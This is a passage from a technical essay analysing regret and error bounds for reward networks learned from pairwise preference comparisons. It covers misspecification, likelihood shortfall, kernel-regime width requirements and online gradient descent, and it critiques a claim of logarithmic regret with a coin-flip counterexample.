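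Asking two people about the same pair would help more. If their answers y and y′ are independent and the network trained on neither, the expected value of (ŷ − y)(ŷ − y′) is (ŷ − f*)², because the noise in each answer averages to zero. Averaging this product over the sample estimates the current network's squared error on those pairs, but requires a second label for each. It doesn't predict the error after the next update or on the pairs that a later policy will choose, and γ has to be set for those errors too.

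Foster and colleagues avoid estimating the misfit. They run several copies of their algorithm, each tuned for a different misfit, under a master algorithm that learns from the observed losses which copies to favour. With K separate actions, the regret is of order

√(K·T·Reg(T)·log T) + ε√K·T,

without prior knowledge of ε. The price is a factor of √(log T) on the first term, about 3.4 at T = 100,000.

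This result only partly solves the problem for reward networks. It still assumes a known Reg(T) relative to the best function in F, so it covers a poorly trained network only if that network can be described as a good learner for some smaller class. It also requires observed losses, whereas a duel reveals only the winner. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (2021) treats the batch setting and also assumes that the learner knows the oracle's estimation rate.

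Other parts of these algorithms tolerate more error. MinMaxDB solves a small convex problem in every round to find its action probabilities, and Saha and Krishnamurthy note that a slack of order K/γ in the solution changes only the constants.

### Fits that fall short of maximum likelihood

For maximum likelihood, the natural measure of a bad fit is the shortfall in log-likelihood relative to the truth,

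D = L(f*) − L(f̂),

where f̂ is the function that training returns. Its effect is easiest to derive for a finite class and n independent comparisons. Let p be the win probability under f and q the win probability under f*. The squared Hellinger distance is

h²(f) = 1 − E[√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))].

It is zero if the two functions always agree and never exceeds 1. Under the true preferences, the average of √(P_f(o)/P_{f*}(o)) over a single comparison is 1 − h²(f). Multiplying over n comparisons gives

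E[exp(½(L(f) − L(f*)))] = (1 − h²(f))^n ≤ exp(−n·h²(f)).

Markov's inequality, applied to each function and summed over F, then shows that with probability at least 1 − δ every f in F satisfies

n·h²(f) ≤ log(|F|/δ) + ½(L(f*) − L(f)).

For the trained function this becomes

h²(f̂) ≤ (log(|F|/δ) + D/2) / n.

A shortfall of D adds D/2 to the term that measures the complexity of the reward class F. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses a Hellinger bound of this kind for the exact maximizer, where D is at most zero. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) covers infinite reward classes by replacing |F| with the number of brackets, which are pairs of functions that bound members of F from below and above.

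The formula gives these values for the class of 2^1000 functions, with δ = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons. The last column uses the bound that (p − q)² is at most twice the squared Hellinger distance.

| D | D per comparison | Bound on h² | Bound on typical error in win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.34 |

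A shortfall of 100 matters little here because the complexity term is already about 700. But a shortfall of 10,000 makes the bound useless, even though it adds only 0.1 per comparison to an irreducible loss of perhaps 0.62.

As in the proof for linear rewards, the fit only has to reach L(f*), not the global maximum. The maximum is usually higher than L(f*) because the best-fitting function also fits some of the noise. In a Bradley-Terry model with ten linear features and plenty of data, the gap is about 5 on average, so stopping 5 below the maximum typically doesn't weaken the guarantee.

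A large network can satisfy the condition trivially by interpolating the data. If it gives every observed click a probability near 1, its log-likelihood is near zero, while L(f*) on 100,000 clicks like those in the earlier example is about −62,000. D is then about −62,000, far better than the proof requires. But the other term, log|F|, is at least 69,000, because a class that can fit every possible labelling of 100,000 comparisons must contain at least 2^100,000 functions. Even after subtracting 31,000 for the negative D, the bound on the typical error in win probability is 0.88, whereas always predicting one half can't be wrong by more than 0.5. A useful guarantee for an interpolating network requires a measure of complexity other than the number of functions the network could represent.

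Unless the network interpolates the data, D can't be computed from a training run, because the run gives L(f̂) but computing L(f*) requires f*. A flat loss curve shows only that further steps have stopped reducing the loss, which was also true of the two-weight network stuck at (0, 0). Knowing how noisy people's choices are on average wouldn't determine D either. If every pair had a true gap of 0.8, L(f*) on 100,000 comparisons would still have a standard deviation of about 117 across datasets. As with squared error, finding a function that fits better in a class of modest size can reveal a shortfall, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out.

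Small errors in the predicted probabilities can become large errors in the rewards, because converting one to the other divides the error by the slope of the logistic function, which is only 0.000045 at a reward gap of 10. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* clips the predicted gaps to keep the slope away from zero. Ordinary training doesn't clip them, and when a network can fit every comparison in its data, the logistic loss keeps falling as the gaps grow. Wang and colleagues prove that some lower bound on the slope is necessary. If the better option always won, comparisons would reveal the ranking of outcomes but not the sizes of the gaps between them, and the choice between a guaranteed middling outcome and a gamble on the best and worst depends on those sizes.

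### Bounds with an explicit optimization term

Some preference-learning papers include the optimization error in the final bound. Nika and colleagues do this most fully, for linear rewards and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalization. Let d_R be the number of reward features, n the number of comparisons and t the number of optimization steps. For a reward model followed by policy training, the shortfall in true reward is of order

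√(d_R/n) + (1 − 1/n)^t + e^(−t)/β,

plus a term for the penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference policy, where β is the strength of that penalty. The e^(−t)/β term comes from policy training, which leaves (1 − 1/n)^t for fitting the reward.

With ten features and 100,000 comparisons, the statistical term is 0.01. The reward-fitting term is still 0.90 after 10,000 steps and takes about 460,000 steps to fall to 0.01. For direct preference optimization, the corresponding term is (1/β)(1 − β/n)^t, which takes about 6.9 million steps to reach 0.01 when β = 0.1. These are upper bounds with constants removed, so they don't predict real training times, but they show that the number of steps must grow with the dataset to keep optimization error from dominating.

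The exponential decay depends on the shape of the loss. For direct preference optimization, Nika and colleagues use the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared norm of the gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the current loss and its minimum. Gradient descent then can't stall above the minimum, because the gradient is zero only where the loss is at its minimum. The two-weight network violates this condition at (0, 0). Extending the result to reward networks would require a similar condition along the training path, which is roughly what researchers try to prove for very wide networks.

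If no linear function matches the true reward, Nika and colleagues' bound for reward-model training gains a constant that neither more data nor more steps will remove. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), they cover three cases: a realizable reward with exact optimization, a realizable reward with approximate optimization, and a non-realizable reward with exact optimization. This list omits a non-realizable reward with approximate optimization, the case that best describes a trained network.

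*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) measures optimization error differently. It bounds how far a learned policy falls short of a human's policy, and defines the optimization loss as the learned policy's preference loss minus the human policy's. As with D, the benchmark is a target policy rather than the global minimum. The bound also includes terms for the mismatch between the preference pairs and ideal ones, and for the difference between the states in the preference data and those the learned policy visits, so perfect optimization would still leave an error.

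In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), the reward model is the exact maximum-likelihood estimate, but the policy need not be optimal for it, and any shortfall in the policy adds to the bound. The derivation above suggests that a shortfall in reward fitting could enter such results in much the same way, through D, but that shortfall is hard to quantify.

### One fitted function is not a confidence set

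Optimistic algorithms need more than a good fit because they search the whole confidence set B, while gradient descent returns a single function. Here β is again the width of B, not a penalty.

Poor fitting alone does limited damage to this approach. Suppose training ends D′ below the maximum and the learner keeps every function within β of the value it reached. This gives the same set as using the true maximum with β + D′ in place of β. The set is larger than necessary, so the learner explores more than it should, but it still contains f* whenever the set within β of the true maximum does.

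The search is more fragile. For each policy, the learner needs the highest value that any reward function in B gives it. An incomplete search finds a value that is too low, so the learner underestimates how good an untried policy might be, with no sign of the error.

Suppose the data compare answers A and B many times but never include C. F may contain functions that fit these data equally well but give C any reward from −3 to 3. Training returns one of them, and which one depends on the starting weights and the details of the optimizer. If the returned function gives A a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, a learner that has only this function has no reason to try C. An optimistic learner would try C because its reward might be 3.

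For linear rewards, an explicit formula gives the uncertainty at each input from the data. Simchi-Levi and Xu explain that this doesn't extend to general classes, because offline guarantees average over contexts and don't provide shrinking confidence intervals for each one. Practitioners often train several networks instead and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. But networks with the same architecture and similar initial weights may all place C near 0. Foster and Rakhlin describe bootstrapping, which refits a model on resampled data, as a heuristic without strong guarantees outside special cases.

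Another algorithm by Wang and colleagues, the Preference-to-Reward Interface, uses the confidence set to determine when human comparisons are needed. It supplies rewards to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, one trajectory (a sequence of situations and actions) at a time. For each new trajectory, it checks whether all the reward functions in the set give roughly the same difference in reward between that trajectory and a fixed reference trajectory. If they do, it returns that difference. Otherwise, it has people compare the two trajectories repeatedly, estimates the difference from how often they prefer the new one, and discards reward functions that no longer fit. If the set were replaced with a single fitted function, the algorithm would never request comparisons, because there would be no other functions to check it against.

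SquareCB, FALCON and MinMaxDB don't have this problem because they choose actions from point predictions, which a network trained by gradient descent does at least produce.

### Small average error and the actions a policy chooses

The Preference-to-Reward Interface requires a learning algorithm that tolerates small reward errors, and the tolerance limits the largest error on any trajectory. For problems with few enough situations and actions to list, Wang and colleagues put this tolerance at order ε/H, where ε is the acceptable loss and H is the number of steps. Keeping the loss to at most 0.1 over ten steps therefore requires every trajectory's reward to be accurate to about 0.01. Training a reward network, however, controls only the average error on its training data.

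As with FALCON, the error can be much larger on answers that a new policy gives often and the old one rarely gave. Let Err be the mean squared error on the old policy's answers, and let C be the average, over those same answers, of the squared ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error on the new policy's answers is at most √(C·Err). If the new policy always gives a kind of answer that the old one gave once in 1,000 times, C is 1,000, and a mean squared error of 0.01 allows an average error of up to 3.2.

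Maximizing the predicted reward tends to select answers whose rewards are overestimated, even if errors are spread evenly across answers. If all answers have the same true reward and their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the highest-scoring of ten answers is overrated by 0.15 on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by 0.32.

A penalty on the policy can limit the damage. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) measures reward error on the reference policy's answers and carries it over to other policies through coverage terms like C. A simplified version of the argument uses the inequality

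√(C·Err) ≤ λC/2 + Err/(2λ), for any λ > 0.

If the learner maximizes predicted reward minus λC/2, the penalty on its own policy cancels the λC/2 in that policy's error bound. The loss is then at most λC* + Err/λ, where C* is the coverage term for the optimal policy, so the bound no longer depends on how far the learned policy is from the data.

The best choice, λ = √(Err/C*), gives a loss of at most 2√(C*·Err). With C* = 10 and Err = 0.01, this bound is 0.63. Like the best γ in the bandit algorithms, the best λ depends on an unknown error. If λ is set for Err = 0.01 but the true Err is 1, the bound is about 32 instead of 6.3.

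## Convergence proofs for very wide networks refitted on all past comparisons

Some proofs show that gradient descent fits a neural network well if the network is extremely wide and its weights stay close to their random starting values. In this setting, called the kernel regime, the network behaves almost like a linear model, so theorems about linear rewards apply to it with corrections. These corrections are small only if the network is far wider than those used in practice.

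### Why a wide network is almost linear

Write s(x; θ) for the score that a network with weights θ gives to an input x, which consists of a context and one option. Near the initial weights θ₀,

s(x; θ) ≈ s(x; θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀),

where g(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights, taken at θ₀. Researchers often pair up initial weights with opposite signs so that the initial score is exactly zero. What remains is a weighted sum of fixed features g(x), one for each weight in the network. The logistic loss of such a model is convex in θ.

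The approximation is accurate if the weights hardly move, and in a wide network small weight movements are enough to change the score. Suppose a network has m hidden units, and its score for one input is the sum of ±max(w_i, 0)/√m over the units, with each w_i starting as a standard normal random number. About half the units are active, meaning w_i is positive. To raise the score by 1, gradient descent moves each active weight by about 2/√m, because the change is spread over about m/2 units. Each active weight therefore moves by about 0.2 in a network of 100 units and 0.02 in one of 10,000. The score is exactly linear in the weights unless a unit switches on or off, which happens to about 4% of the units in the smaller network and 0.4% in the larger one.

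Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, give a short proof for reward networks trained on comparisons. Up to a constant factor, their training objective is

total logistic loss + (mλ/2)·‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where λ sets the strength of a penalty on moving away from θ₀. At θ₀ every predicted gap is zero, so each comparison costs log 2, or 0.69, and the penalty is zero. If training on t comparisons ends with a lower objective than it started with, the penalty is at most 0.69t. Therefore ‖θ − θ₀‖ is at most √(1.4t/(mλ)), which is 0.037 for 1,000 comparisons, λ = 1 and a width of one million.

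The score can still change a lot, because the length of the gradient grows like √m and makes up for the small movement of the weights. The gradient changes only by a fraction of order m^(−1/6), so the features stay almost fixed during training.

### The kernel matrix

In a linear model, a gradient step on one input changes the prediction at another in proportion to the inner product of their features. The kernel matrix H contains these inner products, divided by m and taken in the limit of infinite width. It has a row and a column for each of the TK possible inputs in T rounds with K options each.

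Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, compute H layer by layer from the inputs alone. For a two-layer network and inputs of length 1, their recursion reduces to

H(φ) = [1.5(π − φ)cos φ + sin φ] / π,

where φ is the angle between two inputs in radians. The entry is 1.5 for identical inputs and 0.32 for inputs at a right angle.

The proofs assume that every eigenvalue of H is at least some λ₀ > 0. According to Zhou and colleagues, this holds whenever no two inputs are parallel, but λ₀ may be tiny. The smallest eigenvalue is 1.18 for two inputs at a right angle and 0.003 for two inputs one degree apart. Adding inputs can lower it but never raise it. The two-weight network from the first section violates the assumption if it starts at (0, 0), where its gradient and therefore its kernel are zero.

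If λ₀ is positive and the network is wide enough, Zhou and colleagues show that some weights θ* reproduce any bounded reward function exactly on these inputs:

r(x) = g(x)·(θ* − θ₀), with √m·‖θ* − θ₀‖ ≤ √(2·rᵀH⁻¹r).

On the right, r is the list of true rewards on all TK inputs. Realizability is therefore a conclusion here instead of an assumption. The drawback is the right-hand side, which I abbreviate as S in the formulas below.

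S is small when similar inputs have similar rewards. For example, for two inputs one degree apart, S is 1.2 if both have a reward of 1, but 18 if one has a reward of 1 and the other 0.

The effective dimension is

d_eff = log det(I + H/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ).

The numerator is the sum of log(1 + λ_i/λ) over the eigenvalues λ_i of H, so d_eff roughly counts the eigenvalues that are large compared with λ. For a linear model with d suitably scaled features, d_eff is at most d, however many weights the network has. It depends on the inputs but not on their rewards.

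### NeuralUCB and the cost of each refit

Zhou and colleagues' NeuralUCB learns from observed rewards, not comparisons, using squared loss. In each round it adds a bonus to every option's predicted reward and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is large if the option's gradient differs from those of the options chosen so far. The algorithm then restarts from θ₀ and takes J steps of gradient descent on all past data, with the same kind of penalty on moving away from θ₀.

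With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms, its decision regret is at most

√(d_eff·T) × (ν√d_eff + E + √λ·S),

where ν measures the noise in the rewards. The term E is the optimization error:

E = (λ + C·T·L)·(1 − λ/(TL))^(J/2)·√(T/λ),

where L is the number of layers and C is an unspecified constant. This theorem analyses gradient descent itself and doesn't assume that training reaches the minimum. Zhou and colleagues add that stochastic gradient descent would also work, with a more involved analysis.

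The form of E follows from the curvature of the objective. The penalty contributes curvature mλ in every direction, and the data can add curvature of up to order mTL in some directions. The step size must be of order 1/(mTL) to avoid overshooting in those directions. Along the flattest directions, each step therefore removes only a fraction of about λ/(TL) of the remaining excess loss.

With T = 10,000, L = 2 and λ = C = 1, E starts at 2.0 million and falls by a factor of e every 40,000 steps, so it takes about 580,000 steps to reach 1. After 1,000 steps, the number used in some of the paper's experiments, E is still 1.95 million. The algorithm restarts from θ₀ in every round, so it needs about 5.8 billion steps over all 10,000 rounds. The number of steps grows with the amount of data, as in Nika and colleagues' bound for linear rewards, but doesn't depend on the width.

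The theorem also requires the width to exceed an unspecified polynomial in T, K, L and 1/λ₀. One lemma requires a width of order T⁷, which is 10²⁸ at T = 10,000. Zhou and colleagues think the requirement is probably not tight, and their experiments used widths of 20 and 100.

### When the bound exceeds the number of rounds

If S is modest and training has converged, the bound is of order d_eff·√T, so it guarantees nothing once d_eff reaches √T. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb, Ban and colleagues, 2023) proves that this can happen for both NeuralUCB and NeuralTS, a related algorithm that explores by random sampling.

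Deb and colleagues show that if the inputs keep λ₀ above a constant, d_eff grows almost in proportion to T, and the bound for NeuralTS grows at least like T^(3/2). They also show that if the reward vector has a component of at least constant size along every eigenvector of H, the bounds for both algorithms grow at least linearly in T, because S is large whenever d_eff is small. They describe such a vector as lying at 45 degrees to every eigenvector, which is impossible in more than two dimensions, but the proof uses only the sizes of the components.

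These results show only that the published bounds don't rule out linear regret for either algorithm, not that either algorithm has it.

The standard reply, which Deb and colleagues acknowledge, is that d_eff stays small when the eigenvalues of H fall quickly. The table shows three eigenvalue patterns for T = 10,000, K = 4 and λ = 1. In each, the 40,000 eigenvalues sum to 40,000, and total regret can't exceed 10,000.

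| Eigenvalues of H | d_eff | d_eff·√T | λ₀ | 1/λ₀⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 2,600 | 260,000 | 1 | 1 |
| The i-th proportional to 1/i² | 46 | 4,600 | 0.000015 | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Each half the one before | 7.4 | 740 | 10^(−12,037) | 10^(48,146) |

Deb and colleagues write that polynomial decay is enough to make d_eff grow only logarithmically in T. Based on the middle row, this seems too strong. The eigenvalues of H must sum to order TK, and under that constraint 1/i² decay makes d_eff grow like √T/log T. The guaranteed average regret per round then falls only like 1/log T. Growth is logarithmic when each eigenvalue is half the previous one.

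The last column matters because one of Zhou and colleagues' width requirements is proportional to 1/λ₀⁴. Similar inputs make d_eff small, which improves the regret bound, but they also push λ₀ towards zero, which increases the required width. In the bottom row, the required width is a number with more than 48,000 digits.

A smooth reward, which people sometimes cite in reply, keeps S small but doesn't affect d_eff. A useful bound needs both a smooth reward and inputs with a lot of shared structure.

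### Bradley-Terry labels

Verma and colleagues extend this analysis to pairwise comparisons whose outcomes follow the Bradley-Terry model. Their algorithm retrains a reward network on all past comparisons, then picks the option with the highest score. It compares this option with the one whose score plus a bonus is highest. The bonus is larger for options whose comparison with the first would be more informative. A second version replaces the bonus with random sampling.

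The central theorem bounds the error in every reward gap. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every pair of options x and x′ in every round,

|true gap − predicted gap| ≤ (β + B√(λ/κ) + 1)·u(x, x′) + 2ε.

Here β = √(d_eff + 2log(1/δ))/κ, B is an upper bound on S, and κ is again the smallest slope of the logistic function. The factor u(x, x′) measures how much g(x) − g(x′) differs from the gradient differences of earlier pairs, and ε is the error of the linear approximation. For duels, Verma and colleagues define d_eff from all pairs of options and omit NeuralUCB's division by a logarithm, so it is larger than in NeuralUCB.

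Unlike general function classes, wide networks have an explicit formula for the uncertainty at each input, because they are almost linear. Both versions of the algorithm then have decision regret of order

(√d_eff/κ + B√(λ/κ))·√(d_eff·T),

ignoring logarithms. This grows more slowly than T if d_eff grows more slowly than √T. The rewards lie between −1 and 1, so gaps can reach 2, κ is 0.105, and the factor 1/κ is about 9.5.

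Squaring the theorem's error bound and summing it over the pairs the learner compares gives a total squared error of order d_eff²/κ², if B and λ are held constant and ε is negligible. A reward network that meets the theorem's conditions therefore satisfies the weaker version of the online regression assumption. MinMaxDB could use such a network as its oracle if the contexts don't depend on the network's random initial weights.

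#### Exact stationarity

Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Verma and colleagues don't analyse training. Their proof assumes that the gradient of the objective is exactly zero at the trained weights:

(1/m)·Σ_i (p_i − y_i)·∇_i + λ(θ − θ₀) = 0,

where p_i is the predicted probability that the first option wins comparison i, y_i is 1 if it did and 0 otherwise, and ∇_i is the gradient of the predicted gap. This equation removes the fitting error from the bound and leaves only the noise in the clicks and the error of the linear approximation.

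The proof assumes less than a maximum-likelihood oracle, because it works for any stationary point where the objective is below its starting value, even if that point is not the global minimum. If training stops with a gradient of length ρ instead of zero, the same argument still works, but it adds √m·ρ/√(κλ) to the factor in front of u(x, x′). An engineer can measure ρ after training, whereas computing the likelihood shortfall D from the previous section requires knowing the true reward function. The paper does not prove how many training steps make ρ small enough. Its experiments take 50 steps per refit.

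Verma and colleagues define κ from the true reward gaps, but their proof also needs it to bound the slope at gaps that the trained network predicts. The predicted gaps could be larger than 2, and the bound on weight movement limits them only to order √t. The theorem still holds if κ also covers predicted gaps, but 1/κ could then be much larger than 9.5.

#### The required width

Verma and colleagues give the error of the linear approximation as

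ε = C·m^(−1/6)·√(log m)·L³·(t/λ)^(4/3).

The exponent −1/6 means the network must be extremely wide. Ignoring constants and logarithms, getting the error down to 1/T after T rounds requires m^(1/6) to be at least T^(7/3), so the width m must be of order T¹⁴. For 1,000 comparisons, that is a width of order 10⁴², whereas the paper's experiments used a width of 50.

The stated exponent of t is larger than necessary. Substituting the paper's own bound on weight movement into the preceding line of the proof gives t^(2/3) instead of t^(4/3), which lowers the required width to T¹⁰, still 10³⁰ for 1,000 comparisons.

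Verma and colleagues suggest that their error bound guarantees the quality of the reward models used to train language models. But with 100,000 comparisons, the bound would require a network of width 10⁷⁰, or 10⁵⁰ with the tighter exponent, and no one could build a network that wide.

### A guarantee that includes stochastic gradient descent

*Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning in which people compare the learner's trajectories with those of a fixed baseline policy. The learner fits a two-layer reward network by maximum likelihood, using projected stochastic gradient descent. Whenever a step takes the weights more than a distance R from θ₀, the projection moves them back to that distance.

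Du and colleagues call their result a biased maximum-likelihood guarantee, because the linearized network can't represent the true reward exactly. They assume that the true reward belongs to a class of infinitely wide networks and take its closest match among the linearized ones. The exact maximum-likelihood solution for the linearized network fits the data at least as well as this match, which implies that the two are close, up to click noise and the bias from the imperfect match. The proof by Zhu and colleagues for linear rewards starts with the same comparison, but uses the true reward instead of a match. The weights that stochastic gradient descent returns differ from the exact solution by at most an error that shrinks with the number of steps.

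The final theorem has separate terms for the number of comparisons M, the number of training steps and the width m. The term for comparisons is proportional to 1/(√c·M^(1/4)), where c is the slope of the logistic function at the largest gap the proof allows the network to predict. Du and colleagues bound this gap by the size of the weights, which avoids the difficulty with κ in the duelling proof. But their size grows like √m, so c shrinks exponentially in √m.

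If we set the width to 100 and the paper's other constants in this gap to 1, and ignore R, the largest gap is 20 and c is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. M then has to be of order 1/c², or about 2 × 10¹⁷ comparisons, and the number of training steps has to grow in the same way. The approximation error shrinks only like m^(−1/16), which is 0.75 at this width. Reducing it to 0.1 requires a width of 10¹⁶, and the number of comparisons would then have about 174 million digits. Du and colleagues cover all the sources of error in fitting a reward network to comparisons, but their bound isn't small for any realistic combination of width and data.

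### Feature learning

A nonconvex loss doesn't by itself prevent a network from serving as an oracle. In the kernel regime, gradient descent from a random start provably finds a good fit, given enough width and enough steps, because the network is effectively a linear model with fixed features, for which the loss is convex.

Those features come from the random initial weights, before any training. For the two-layer kernel above, the similarity of two inputs depends only on the angle between them. Suppose each answer has 20 measured properties and people care about only one. A network that learned features could learn to ignore the other 19, so each comparison would inform its predictions about all answers that share the relevant property. In the kernel regime, training doesn't change how similar the network treats two answers that differ only in irrelevant properties, however many comparisons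 it uses.

Zhou and colleagues describe a variant of NeuralUCB that skips network training and fits only the linear approximation at θ₀. Its regret bound is comparable to NeuralUCB's, but NeuralUCB did better in their experiments. The bound therefore can't explain the advantage of training the network, and they leave analysis beyond the kernel regime to future work.

The assumptions of these proofs fit reward models built on language models even less well, because those models start from pretrained weights instead of random ones. Engineers use pretrained weights because pretraining has already produced useful features, and a theory based on random features cannot represent that benefit.

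## Regret proofs for networks updated after each comparison

The NeuralUCB theorem requires refitting the network on all past data in every round, which takes about 5.8 billion gradient steps over 10,000 rounds. Online gradient descent takes one step on each new comparison, so it needs only 10,000. It is proven to be an online regression oracle for linear functions, but to be one for networks, it would need a regret bound that holds on every sequence of comparisons.

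### Almost convex losses

Chen, Minasyan and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control*, prove a bound of this kind for wide networks whose weights stay within a distance R of their starting values. Their proof replaces convexity with a weaker property, near convexity or almost convexity. A loss ℓ has this property over a region, with error ε, if any two weight settings θ and θ′ in the region satisfy

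ℓ(θ) ≥ ℓ(θ′) + ∇ℓ(θ′)·(θ − θ′) − ε.

When ε = 0, this condition is ordinary convexity, and a tangent never rises above the graph. A positive ε lets the tangent rise above it by up to ε. In the two-weight network from the first section, the tangent at (0, 0) is flat at a height of 0.69, while the loss at (2, 2) is 0.018. Any region that contains both points therefore needs an ε of at least 0.67, nearly the whole loss at (0, 0).

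In a wide network, ε can be much smaller. Chen and colleagues first treat a two-layer network with m hidden units and a smooth activation function, in which only the first layer is trained. Let C limit the slope and curvature of the activation function, and let L limit the slope of the loss as the score changes. The loss is convex in the score, so it can fail to be convex in the weights only because the score isn't linear in them. Each hidden unit enters the score with a factor of 1/√m, which keeps the score's curvature below C/√m. Two points in the ball are at most 2R apart, so the score differs from its tangent by at most (C/√m)·(2R)²/2. Multiplying by L gives

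ε = 2CLR²/√m.

With C = L = 1 and R = 10, ε is 0.2 at a width of one million and 0.002 at a width of ten billion.

### One gradient step per comparison

After each outcome, the algorithm takes one gradient step on the newest loss and, like the method of Du and colleagues, projects the weights back into the ball if they leave it. Let θ* be the best weights in the ball in hindsight. Near convexity gives

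ℓ_t(θ_t) − ℓ_t(θ*) ≤ ∇ℓ_t(θ_t)·(θ_t − θ*) + ε.

When the product on the right is large, a small enough step against the gradient brings the weights closer to θ*. This can't happen too often, because the weights are never more than 2R from θ* in the first place. With step sizes that shrink like 1/√t, summing over the rounds gives

prediction regret ≤ 3CLR√T + 2CLR²T/√m.

The bound holds for every sequence, even if the outcomes don't come from any f*. The second term is no larger than the first if the width is at least (4/9)R²T, which is 4.4 million for R = 10 and T = 100,000 comparisons. With 1,000 input features, the first layer would have 4.4 billion weights. This shape would be very unusual, but engineers could build such a network, unlike the network of width 10⁵⁰ that the duelling proof requires.

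Chen and colleagues also show that any algorithm with a regret bound for convex losses, not just gradient descent, can update the network. The resulting regret bound is the algorithm's own bound plus εT. They mention Adagrad and Adam, adaptive methods that engineers commonly use.

Chen and colleagues don't consider duels, but their bound can be extended to a reward network in a few lines. The predicted gap is the difference between two scores computed with the same weights, so its slope and curvature are at most twice those of a single score, which doubles the regret bound. The logistic loss has a slope of at most 1, so L = 1. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected total squared distance from f* is at most twice the regret. So if some network in the ball computes the true rewards, a reward network trained this way satisfies the weaker version of the online regression assumption, with Reg(T)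 of order R√T.

Putting this into the theorem for MinMaxDB gives decision regret of order √K·T^(3/4), the same rate in T as for linear functions. With ten options, C = 1, R = 10 and a network wide enough to make the second term negligible, the bound falls to 0.1 per round only after about 360 billion comparisons. These are worst-case constants, so the number of comparisons actually needed could be far smaller.

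For deeper networks, Chen and colleagues relate regret to the interpolation dimension k. A class has interpolation dimension at least k if it can fit any labels on any k inputs at least γ apart. The main term in their regret bound over T rounds is of order k³√T/γ, and the required width grows like k³⁶. With k = 10, the width is of order 10³⁶, and k³√T is smaller than T only after a million rounds. A class that could fit all T labels would have k = T, giving a bound of order T^3.5. The guarantee is therefore useful only against networks that can fit far fewer than T labels.

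### A claim of logarithmic regret

For linear functions with d features, better methods than gradient descent have prediction regret of order d log T. This bound isn't useful for a wide network, which has more weights than comparisons. Deb and colleagues (ICLR 2024) claim prediction regret of order log T for wide networks, regardless of the number of weights.

The improvement would reduce decision regret from order √K·T^(3/4) to order √(KT log T). With ten options and all constants set to one, the average regret would fall to 0.1 after about 9,100 rounds instead of a million.

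Their analysis covers observed outcomes y between 0 and 1, with a loss of ½(ŷ − y)². It relies on quadratic growth, a condition that the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition implies. A loss has quadratic growth with constant μ if, at every θ, it exceeds its minimum by at least (μ/2)‖θ − θ*‖², where θ* is now the minimizer nearest to θ. If each round's loss is almost convex, has quadratic growth and has only one minimizer, Deb and colleagues prove that

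regret ≤ O((L²/μ)·log T) + εT + 2 × (total loss of the best network in the ball).

The proof uses step sizes that shrink like 1/t, which leave a sum of squared distances between the current weights and the comparator (the network whose loss the algorithm is trying to match). For strongly convex losses, the curvature cancels this sum. Here, quadratic growth instead bounds the distance from each to the minimizer of that round's loss, and therefore the distance between them. This argument works only if both distances are measured to the same minimizer, so the theorem requires the minimizer to be unique. The comparator's distance from the minimizer produces the last term in the bound.

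#### Making the minimum unique

A network's loss on one outcome has many minimizers, because fitting that outcome puts only one constraint on all the weights. Deb and colleagues add a small random perturbation to the prediction:

f̃(θ; x) = f(θ; x) + (c/m^(1/4))·Σ_j s_j(θ_j − θ₀,_j),

where each s_j is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Averaged over the random signs, the perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged but adds c²‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2√m) to the loss. On average, then, it acts as a penalty on moving away from the initial weights, like the one in NeuralUCB. If c is large enough, the penalty's curvature outweighs any negative curvature from the network, which is also of order 1/√m.

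Averaging over every pattern of signs is computationally infeasible, so the algorithm uses about 8 log m random patterns, where m is the network's width, or 111 patterns at a width of one million. Deb and colleagues leave the perturbation out of their main experiments.

#### Removing the last term

The regret bound includes twice the total loss of the best network in the ball, which could grow in proportion to T. Deb and colleagues remove this term by interpolation. They state that if the smallest kernel eigenvalue λ₀ is positive and the width is at least of order T⁴, then for any T outcomes, some network in the ball fits them exactly. The ball's radius for each hidden layer is of order √T/λ₀.

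The best unperturbed network would then have zero loss, and the perturbation's total contribution stays bounded if the network is wide enough. Deb and colleagues conclude that the algorithm's total loss, as well as its regret, is of order log T.

Using this network as the oracle in SquareCB gives NeuSquareCB, which has a claimed decision regret of order √(KT), ignoring logarithms. A second algorithm, NeuFastCB, uses logarithmic loss and a different exploration rule. Its claimed regret is of order √(KL*) + K, where L* is the total loss of the best policy. This would be much smaller than √(KT) in problems where the best policy incurs little loss.

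### A test with coin flips

A simple test, which is not in the paper, contradicts these claims. Suppose every outcome is a fair coin flip, either 0 or 1. The true mean is one half for every input, so a constant function is enough for realizability. A prediction ŷ has an expected loss of

½(ŷ − ½)² + 1/8.

Every predictor therefore has an expected total loss of at least T/8, even with unlimited computing power. Over a million rounds that is 125,000, while log T is about 14. A total loss much below T/16 is extremely unlikely over a long run, because whatever the prediction, the outcome is at least one half away from it with probability at least one half.

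A network that fits all the outcomes in hindsight has zero loss. Against a class that contains such a network for every sequence of flips, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least T/8. This includes the predictor that always outputs one half, even though its distance from f* is zero, which makes it the best possible oracle for SquareCB. Regret against an interpolating class measures the predictor's inability to predict the noise, which is unrelated to the quality of its decisions.

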